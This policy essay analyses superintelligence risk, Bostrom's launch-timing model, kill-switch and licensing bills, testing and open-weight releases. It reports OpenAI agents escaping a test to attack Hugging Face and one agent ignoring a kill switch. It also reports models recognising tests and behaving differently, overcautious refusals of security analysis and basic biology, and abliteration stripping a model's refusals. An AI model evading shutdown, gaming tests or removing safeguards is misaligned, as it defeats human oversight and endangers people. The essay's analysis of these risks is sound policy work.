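Many economists give less weight to benefits the further away they are. Bostrom tests a discount rate of 3 percent a year, at which a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. A 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, while a 40-year life is still worth about 18. This lowers the 97 percent limit to 44 percent.

He next assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which moves the launch date earlier again. But even an infinitely good future would not always justify launching at once, because people would still want to improve their chances of reaching it.

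Bostrom also considers that extra years may be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even though it wouldn't change the number of years they could expect to live on average. Following research in health economics, he assumes that a life ten times as long is worth only about five and a half times as much.

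| Assumptions, each added to those above | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Wait from a 50% risk that falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 61% | 8.4 years |

The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the limits below the first row follow from his settings. The 97 percent figure depends heavily on giving full weight to years in the distant future. The recommended wait is fairly stable in this example, but much less so if safety research is slow. When research cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, the 3 percent discount rate alone changes the recommended wait from none to 29 years. Bostrom reports that the economist Charles Jones, using a different model, also found that the result depended strongly on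 how quickly extra benefits lose their value.

### Move fast, then pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can study that system directly and use it to help with the research. In his main scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months, then by 25 percent over the next year and 5 percent a year for the five years after that. From then on, it falls by only 2 percent a year.

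If the risk is 20 percent when the system first exists, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the period of rapid progress. By launch, the risk would have fallen to about 10 percent. The best pause is less than four months if the starting risk is 5 percent, and a little over six years if it is 80 percent or more.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker choose how fast to build the system, and he sums up the resulting approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system is otherwise five years away and the risk is 20 percent, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

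On this model, a ban on training therefore comes at the wrong time, because it delays the period when safety research is most productive. But Bostrom assumes this period of rapid progress will occur and has no data to measure it. He also assumes that developers can control the system while they study it, which supporters of a ban doubt. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped during a test. If a system can do great harm before launch, hurrying to build one is dangerous even if its developers intend to pause.

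Bostrom's conclusion may also depend on law more than it seems to. A company that is ahead can pause by giving up some of its lead, but he says leads are now only a few months long. A pause of more than a year would therefore probably need an agreement among companies or a government order.

In another version of the model, developers do not know the risk and must test for it. They start by treating seven risk levels, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. They run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A single test hardly distinguishes a system with a 10 percent risk, which passes nine times out of ten, from one with a 20 percent risk, which passes eight times out of ten. It is much more likely to expose a system with a 95 percent risk.

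In the main scenario, such tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a second scenario, where research stays productive for longer, the tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the risk. Tests help in both cases because developers can launch a promising system early and hold back a bad one. A fixed-length ban does not allow this, though a pause that ends when systems pass their tests could. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

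Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He treats the launch date as something a single person could set, which nobody can do in reality. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could make matters worse.

### Old, ill and poor people

The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old can wait 15 years for a safer launch, but an 85-year-old with heart failure probably cannot. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain from an earlier, riskier launch. Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and Bostrom argues that doing so here would favour an earlier launch. Poor people's shorter remaining life expectancy strengthens the case for launching earlier.

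What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view leads to the opposite conclusion. It holds that a person who has reached about 70 has had a complete life and gains little from more years, so old people would benefit much less from a launch, while young people would still have decades to lose. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it, which a successful superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That suggests they valued staying alive even in poor health, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

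The argument also assumes that poor people would receive the treatments. Bostrom leaves aside most questions about who would benefit, including whether citizens of the country that leads in AI would gain more than others. If only one person in ten received the extra centuries, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would still be 77 percent. But the other nine would face the risk of extinction and gain nothing, so giving priority to the worst-off could become a reason against an early launch.

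### Objections from Häggström

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, writes that Bostrom's paper shocked readers who knew him as a leading advocate of protecting humanity from extinction. His main objection is that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges the omission, but Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets him disown the conclusion whenever a critic calls it reckless. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before one that includes future generations, since the second might never appear if a superintelligence kills everyone in the meantime.

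Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would find it absurd to be asked. Neither he nor Bostrom offers a survey on whether people would accept the gamble. A defender of Bostrom could reply that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström considers that a kind of paternalism. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

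Bostrom answered similar objections from other critics in a forum discussion. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it worth working out because it might be part of a more plausible view. On people's wishes, he replied that concern for one's children favours a later launch, while concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. One critic predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speeding up AI, and Bostrom called that plausible.

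The reply about the world not ending seems too quick, because a person-affecting view can count a living person's wish for humanity to outlive her as one of her interests. Counting even a modest wish of this kind matters a great deal. In the worked example, if the wait were 20 years instead of nine and a half, people now alive would lose about 10 percent of their expected years, but the risk of extinction would fall from 19 percent to 7 percent. Many parents might think that worthwhile.

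Governments do spend much more on their present citizens than on people who may live in a thousand years, but this doesn't mean that politicians accept a risk of humanity having no future.

### Evidence for the cures

Nobody can test what a superintelligence would do for medicine before one exists. Bostrom says it could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health, and cites a 1999 book on nanomedicine, his own 2014 book and a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Their arguments that such treatments are possible are much weaker evidence than a successful trial would be. The figure of 1,400 years is calculated from real death rates among young adults, but it also assumes that a treatment could keep everyone at those rates for good.

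If every future year counts equally, weak evidence makes little difference. In Bostrom's forum discussion, another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality. The calculation below supports this objection. It gives the highest risk of extinction at which launching now beats never launching, assuming people would otherwise live another 40 years.

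| Chance that a safe launch would bring 1,400-year lives | Limit if every year counts equally | Limit with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

In the middle column, a 1 percent chance of success would justify a 25 percent risk of killing everyone. Most people would conclude that something is wrong with the rule. With discounting, the medical evidence becomes decisive. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent should then prefer launching now to never launching only if they think the chance of such long lives is above about 14 percent.

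The best launch date also depends on the size of the gain. In the worked example, if a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the best date would be about 20 years away, when the risk had fallen below 7 percent.

In Bostrom's models, the death rate falls as soon as a superintelligence is launched. Yet he doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths, because most treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach people around the world. A ten-year lag after launch would lower the simple limit only from 97 to 96 percent, but would lower the limit with the 3 percent discount rate from 44 to 31 percent.

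Medical successes by existing AI systems are evidence for both sides. They make it more believable that a superintelligence could achieve much more. But they also show what people can gain under a ban on superintelligence that leaves existing systems legal.

If the permitted systems helped to slow ageing, the case for a long wait would be much stronger. Bostrom imagines that people could confidently expect the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of dying first than they now face over ten years.

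## The case for licensing and testing in place of a ban

A ban on frontier AI fails the necessity condition if a milder law would protect people equally well, however dangerous the technology is. Opponents of a ban who still worry about AI have proposed several milder options. The mildest leaves AI to the ordinary courts. The strictest requires companies to ask the government's permission before they train or release a model, which can come very close to a ban.

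### Existing law and liability

Hacking, fraud and murder are crimes whether or not the criminal uses AI, so some people think the state should punish harmful conduct and leave developers alone. Schlangen objected in *Reason* that Sanders and Casar's bill would criminalise current AI because of what future AI might do. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-time sceptics of environmental doom predictions, accepts that AI can do terrible damage. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping than either side thinks.

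Relying on existing law puts very little burden on developers, and it covers someone who uses a model to empty a bank account. It covers much less when nobody meant any harm, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. For example, no human told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Punishment also comes after the damage, so it is no use if the damage is human extinction.

Civil liability reaches further, because people can sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a report that senators were drafting a bill in September 2026 to make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. The risk of a lawsuit gives a company a financial reason to be careful in advance, but the company's losses are limited to its assets.

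Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sees a 1 percent chance that its next model will cause $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company expects to pay only $10 billion, because it would go bankrupt after paying $1 trillion. If a delay costing $20 billion would remove the risk, the company would lose money by delaying, even though the delay would prevent expected damage worth 25 times its cost.

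Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants regulation in addition to liability, and thinks obeying the regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Amodei on much else but agrees with both points.

### The power to stop a model

Two bills from July 2026 would let an official halt a model without outlawing any kind of model in advance. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which Rep. Trahan's office explains in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act comes from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran.

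| | Frontier Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Systems that took over $100 million of computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them |
| When an official can act | A model poses an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | An incident has happened, such as a loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million of damage |
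| What the official can stop | Development, release and internal use | Running the system and giving users access |
| Length of an order | 45 days at first, then 90, renewable on a fresh finding | No limit stated |
| Highest fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The Kill Switch bill would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. This should cost little in normal times, since a company that runs a model on its own computers can already cut off its users. An actual shutdown could be expensive if hospitals or power companies depended on the model, and the Department of Homeland Security would have to consider that when writing the rules.

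*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes Lieu as saying the Hugging Face attack showed the need for mandatory safeguards. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) might not have covered that attack. It counts only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test, although a court could decide that breaking into another company falls outside one. The bill also defines a covered company partly by whether it offers the system to others, and most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. Homeland Security could widen that definition by rule, but the bill gives it no power to change the exclusion for tests.

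A shutdown order cannot disable copies that other people have made of published weights, and it may fail even on the developer's own computers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and that someone had to stop it manually. ControlAI supports the Kill Switch bill, but its founder argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

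Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could act before any damage occurred. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed inspector, who could see their unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. The inspector would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard is much like Feinberg's test for risky conduct, except that an inspector would apply it to one company's models instead of a legislature applying it to all models. For the next tier of developers, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, an auditor would check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company with a bad plan could still pass.

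*Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes this bill for making developers report any loss of control, even a harmless one, while letting the secretary suspend a model only if many lives or a great deal of property were in imminent danger. A system that was rapidly automating AI research might never meet that condition, even if it was a major step towards superintelligence. The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts, and Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further.

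The Frontier Act was still in committee in September. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill could win 60 votes in the new Senate but would struggle to get the 67 needed to override a presidential veto. He thinks kill switches might have enough support in both parties. Passing a mild law would protect more people than proposing a ban that fails.

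### Regulating companies instead of models

The Frontier Act allows the government to raise its compute threshold but not to lower it. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year. If that continues, in two years about 10^25 operations would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 10^26. A developer that had never trained anything larger would not have to report to the government or meet any other requirement under the Act.

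Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger for other reasons too. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gives better answers when given more time to work on a question, so its ability depends partly on the computing power it uses after training. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10^26-operation threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month. Counting the operations is also difficult, because lawmakers have to decide whether to include the extra work when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, or when one model writes the training data for another.

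Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, much as governments supervise banks and insurers. In the United States this would cover roughly five to ten firms. Regulators could then examine what no test of a model reveals, such as how the company guards its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. They could also examine models that it uses only internally.

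The burden would fall on a few rich companies, but the rule would miss a small firm that discovered a cheap way to build a dangerous model, or someone who altered a downloaded model. Ball and Ramakrishnan settle only whom to regulate and deliberately leave open how strict the rules should be, so a government could combine their trigger with anything from an annual report to a ban.

### Tests and a slower pace

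*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* proposes that Britain make safety tests before release compulsory. It points out that most frontier companies have already promised to run such tests voluntarily, so the extra cost should be modest. A test could catch, before the public can use it, a model that gives good advice on making a biological weapon. The test would come too late if thieves had already stolen the weights or the system had escaped during training.

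*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) went further and called on companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with similar faults but greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

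The essay proposes three steps, none of which would halt training. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, similar to the access some bank supervisors have at banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

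Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying them to learn how to control powerful AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause relies on the same idea, that safety research goes fastest when there is a powerful system to study.

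At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into an outline for a law. Amodei rejects comparing AI to a dice roll with fixed odds, saying that the risk depends on how carefully people build it and can become very small. If he is right, a ban is unnecessary. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

Anthropic's head has proposed mandatory tests carried out by government agencies or licensed private firms, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. According to Punto Informatico's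 *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, it has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and has given six METR researchers access similar to its staff's since mid-October.

Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI told reporters that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically, Common Dreams reports. Simple arithmetic partly supports him. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations of models a year if each generation helped create the next. If a generation now takes six months, progress could still double in speed, but without the wait there would be no such limit.

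### When a licence amounts to a ban

A licensing law makes it illegal to train or release a covered model until the government approves it. How restrictive this is depends on how hard approval is to get. Suppose an application costs $200 million to prepare and an approved model would earn $2 billion. If the chance of approval is below 10 percent, no sensible company applies, and every covered model stays illegal even though the regulator has never refused one.

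Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a June 2026 order requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all its customers, although the order did not forbid access by Americans. Presumably the company could not reliably tell who was foreign. For almost three weeks, the licence requirement had nearly the same effect as a ban on using the two models.

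The Commerce Department lifted the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users then complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Supporters of licensing can still call the episode a success, because the government obtained new safeguards and customers got the model back within three weeks, whereas a ban would have stayed in place until Congress repealed it.

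Licences can also stall for years. In *The NRC’s Problem Isn’t Caution. It’s Architecture*, Stein describes how, when only three of the five seats on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission are filled, one member can block a decision by not voting. Stein attributes much of the delay to a system that sets numerical safety goals but leaves the benefits of nuclear power out of the formal decision. An AI regulator might have a similar bias, since the public would blame it for a catastrophe but wouldn't know if a delayed licence had kept a drug from being discovered.

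Anyone who prefers licensing to a ban should say what evidence would earn a licence. If no developer can produce that evidence today, the licensing law amounts to a pause. Sanders and Casar's pause would become a licensing system once their new department was running.

### Systems that behave well only under test

Supporters of a ban doubt that any developer can produce the evidence. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. Even a simple system can pass its tests and then fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor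 had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

A frontier model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Evaluators found in 2026 that some models could do this, and that developers' own monitors missed some misconduct. More testing does not necessarily help. If one superintelligent system in ten would be fatal and a test catches 90 percent of those, a second, independent test would cut the chance that a system that passes is fatal from about 1 percent to 0.1 percent. But if half of the fatal systems recognise every test and behave well, that chance is 5.8 percent after one test and 5.3 percent after two.

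The other part of the objection is that testers may depend too much on the companies they test. Companies hold most of the evidence and employ most of the experts, and the Frontier Act lets developers pay their own auditors. An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Westover and Sheffield warn that companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Common Dreams also quotes, thinks Amodei's proposals are sensible but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them. The one federal bill the company had backed, a draft from October, is much weaker than Amodei's outline. According to Tom's Hardware, it would let the government block a model only if the risk was as large as in the Frontier Act and the Commerce Department had first persuaded a federal judge.

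Supporters of testing can answer part of this. The Frontier Act would bar auditors from having a financial stake in the developer. An inspector would lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. Amodei's embedded evaluators would watch the training process as well as the finished model, so they could still become suspicious of a system that behaved perfectly in its final test.

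Doubts about testing do not by themselves favour a ban over a strict licence, because a regulator who cannot tell whether a model is safe can refuse to approve it. The main disagreement is over who should bear the burden of proof. Under the Frontier Act, the secretary has to justify a suspension, so a developer can go ahead when tests are inconclusive. A licensing law that requires proof of safety would stop the developer in that case. Doubts about testing are therefore a strong objection to the Frontier Act's approach, but they count against such a licensing law only if the regulator gives in to pressure.

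Experiments could measure how reliably tests detect dangerous behaviour. A developer could secretly train 30 models with hidden dangerous behaviours and mix them with ordinary ones for outside inspectors to examine. If the inspectors found all 30, they could be about 95 percent confident of catching at least nine in ten flaws of that kind. Flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones, so regulators should also compare models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted, which researchers exposed by measuring emissions on the open road. Evidence against testing would include a serious incident involving a model that had passed a test for exactly that behaviour, or a regulator that approved everything while its own staff raised alarms.

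A government could collect much of this evidence on today's frontier models within a few years, and good results would make a ban on those models hard to justify. Nobody can run the same experiments on a superintelligence without building one, so the argument that testing makes a ban unnecessary is considerably weaker against a ban limited to superintelligence.

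## Whether publishing model weights should be banned

Licensing and testing suit models that companies keep on their own computers, because a regulator who approves a model by mistake can still order the company to switch it off. A regulator can't undo an open release this way, so open releases need separate treatment.

The dispute became urgent in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model approached the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had considered the year before whether to put several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist. American firms would then have needed a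 licence to use those companies' models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now spoke of sanctions.

### What publication changes

An open release also ends the developer's control over a model's safeguards. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They used a technique called abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. The altered model could still do most of its normal tasks.

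Because nobody can undo a release, a short delay for testing may be justified. Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit a month, with a 2 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm once it is public. A month of tests that catch 80 percent of dangerous models gives up 10 units of benefit and prevents an expected 16 units of harm. In August 2026, Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But testing prevents almost no harm if equally dangerous weights are already public.

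Most of the harm from an open release is remote harm, because it occurs only if someone else decides to misuse the model. Justifying a ban on release therefore requires evidence about what potential misusers would do with the weights and what they can already do without them.

### Amodei's worry about biology

Dario Amodei set out the best-known case for caution in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. His main concern is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, and this concern applies whether or not anyone publishes the weights. His second concern is misuse, and he thinks the risk may be higher with open models than with closed ones.

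Publishing a model helps defenders as well as attackers, so much depends on which side gains more. Amodei fears that in biology attackers will, because a sufficiently capable model might let people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei's example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried covid vaccines into production. Amodei presents the fear about biology as one that tests could confirm or dispel, and gives no measurements in the post.

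The post also denies that Anthropic has ever called for a ban on open models, and describes those without dangerous abilities as "a public good". Amodei thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because terrorists and criminals are rarely legitimate American businesses. The post proposes tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It also calls for compulsory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to cover China too to be effective.

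Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, considers Anthropic's stated opposition to a ban hollow, because the company would still restrict what makes open models good. Masnick sees distillation as learning from other people's work, much as Anthropic's models learned from books, and considers it nonsense to call this theft.

Mandatory tests could restrict open models even more than rules on distillation. Since people who download a model can remove its safeguards, a fair test of an open model has to examine it without those safeguards. The same model might then pass as a private service but fail as an open release. If every highly capable model failed as an open release, a testing law would amount to a ban on releasing such models openly.

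A developer could avoid this by leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot tried to do so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November, by removing hacking data from the training material. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions. The precautions therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still beat its predecessor.

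### The letters against restriction

Three days before Amodei's post, 25 companies and organisations signed a letter led by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they urge Washington not to restrict open models prematurely. They argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced AI without training it themselves, let customers keep control of their own data, and let outsiders examine models and find flaws. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

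None of the 25 companies that first signed the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed within days. Anthropic was then the only frontier company that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* accuse Anthropic of disparaging open models to protect its business from cheaper rivals. But both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips used to run open models.

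Nearly 200 startups had written to President Trump two days before the industry letter, asking for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. They cited a survey in which almost half of the responding founders used open models in their products. They wrote that denying them foreign models would be "a tax on intelligence" that their competitors abroad would not face.

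The industry letter also warns that a few companies holding all the advanced models would be single points of failure with too much power. Some supporters of a ban on training share this fear, and would stop anyone from building such systems. Open release is only a partial remedy, because the largest models need equipment that few people own. Mozilla's report on open-source AI lists 64 or more specialised chips for running Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Publishing the weights does let many hosting companies offer the same model, and their competition keeps the price down. This weakens the developer's power over customers, though most people still depend on somebody else's computers.

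JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer and venture-capital partner who writes for the Atlantic Council, sums up another objection as "conduct, not code". Schnapper-Casteras argues that US officials have panicked about software before, notably over strong encryption in the 1990s, and in the end did not ban it. Schnapper-Casteras therefore wants the government to prosecute people who use false accounts or steal trade secrets, restrict access to advanced chips, and decline to buy models it distrusts. This advice suits fraud and ordinary hacking, where the police have some chance of catching the culprit and a prison sentence may deter others. It is much less convincing for a pandemic, because prosecuting someone afterwards could not undo the harm.

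### The Hugging Face investigation

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff asked leading AI models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, presumably because attackers and victims ask much the same questions about how an intrusion works. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model it ran on its own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

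The episode supports the industry letter's claim that defenders need capable models they control. A company responding to a break-in may also not want to send its records to somebody else's computers. But GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier, so a ban that covered only the most capable models could have left it legal. Companies that sell closed models could also verify security workers in advance and relax the safeguards for them. Such a scheme would have to grant access within hours, though, since a victim can't wait weeks for approval.

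### Marginal risk

Both sides can tell alarming or reassuring stories about a published model. The usual way to compare them is to estimate its marginal risk, which leaves out whatever people could have done anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps:

1. Describe the threat precisely, including who would misuse the model and how. "Cybercrime" is too vague, whereas "criminals without much skill writing software that locks hospital records" can be studied.
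2. Estimate how much of this harm people already do without open models.
3. Find out how well existing defences, such as backups and security updates, already limit it.
4. Look for evidence of what the open model adds to the risk that remains.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the addition, perhaps with the same model.
6. State the assumptions and what is still uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, also considered marginal risk in its report on open models. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify either restricting open models or ruling out future restrictions. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and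 be ready to act.

A test of this kind can miss a danger that builds up gradually. Suppose a government allows any release that adds less than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Ten releases that each add 0.3 points over the one before would all pass, but together they would raise the chance by three points.

The government could instead compare each release with the tools that people had on a fixed date. This would show the total added risk, but the government might then forbid a model that added none, because earlier releases had already used up the permitted risk. The right comparison depends on what the law can stop. A law that can stop only one release prevents the 0.3 points that release adds, while an agreement covering all ten prevents the full three points. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible test for a single country deciding about a single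 model, but a poor one for governments negotiating a treaty.

### What open models add to misuse

Measuring marginal risk in biology requires comparing people who have an AI model with similar people who have only ordinary sources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports such a comparison. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work resembling the steps for making a virus, either with AI models or with the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

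This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but today's open models are much more capable. Tests of the newer ones mostly measure what they know and whether they refuse. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The nonprofit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking. The model refused none of the test tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Neither result shows whether the model would enable a novice to make a weapon they could not make without it.

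There is more evidence on hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on the same network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network was an easy target because it had a deliberate way in and nobody was defending it.

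The two institutes also gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into attacks. It never produced an attack that could run any program on the victim's computer, which is the most serious result. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. GLM-5.3 appeared a few weeks later, and in Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model from April. The institutes and Anthropic may have counted success differently, but open models seem to have gone from no successes to about one in eight attempts within weeks.

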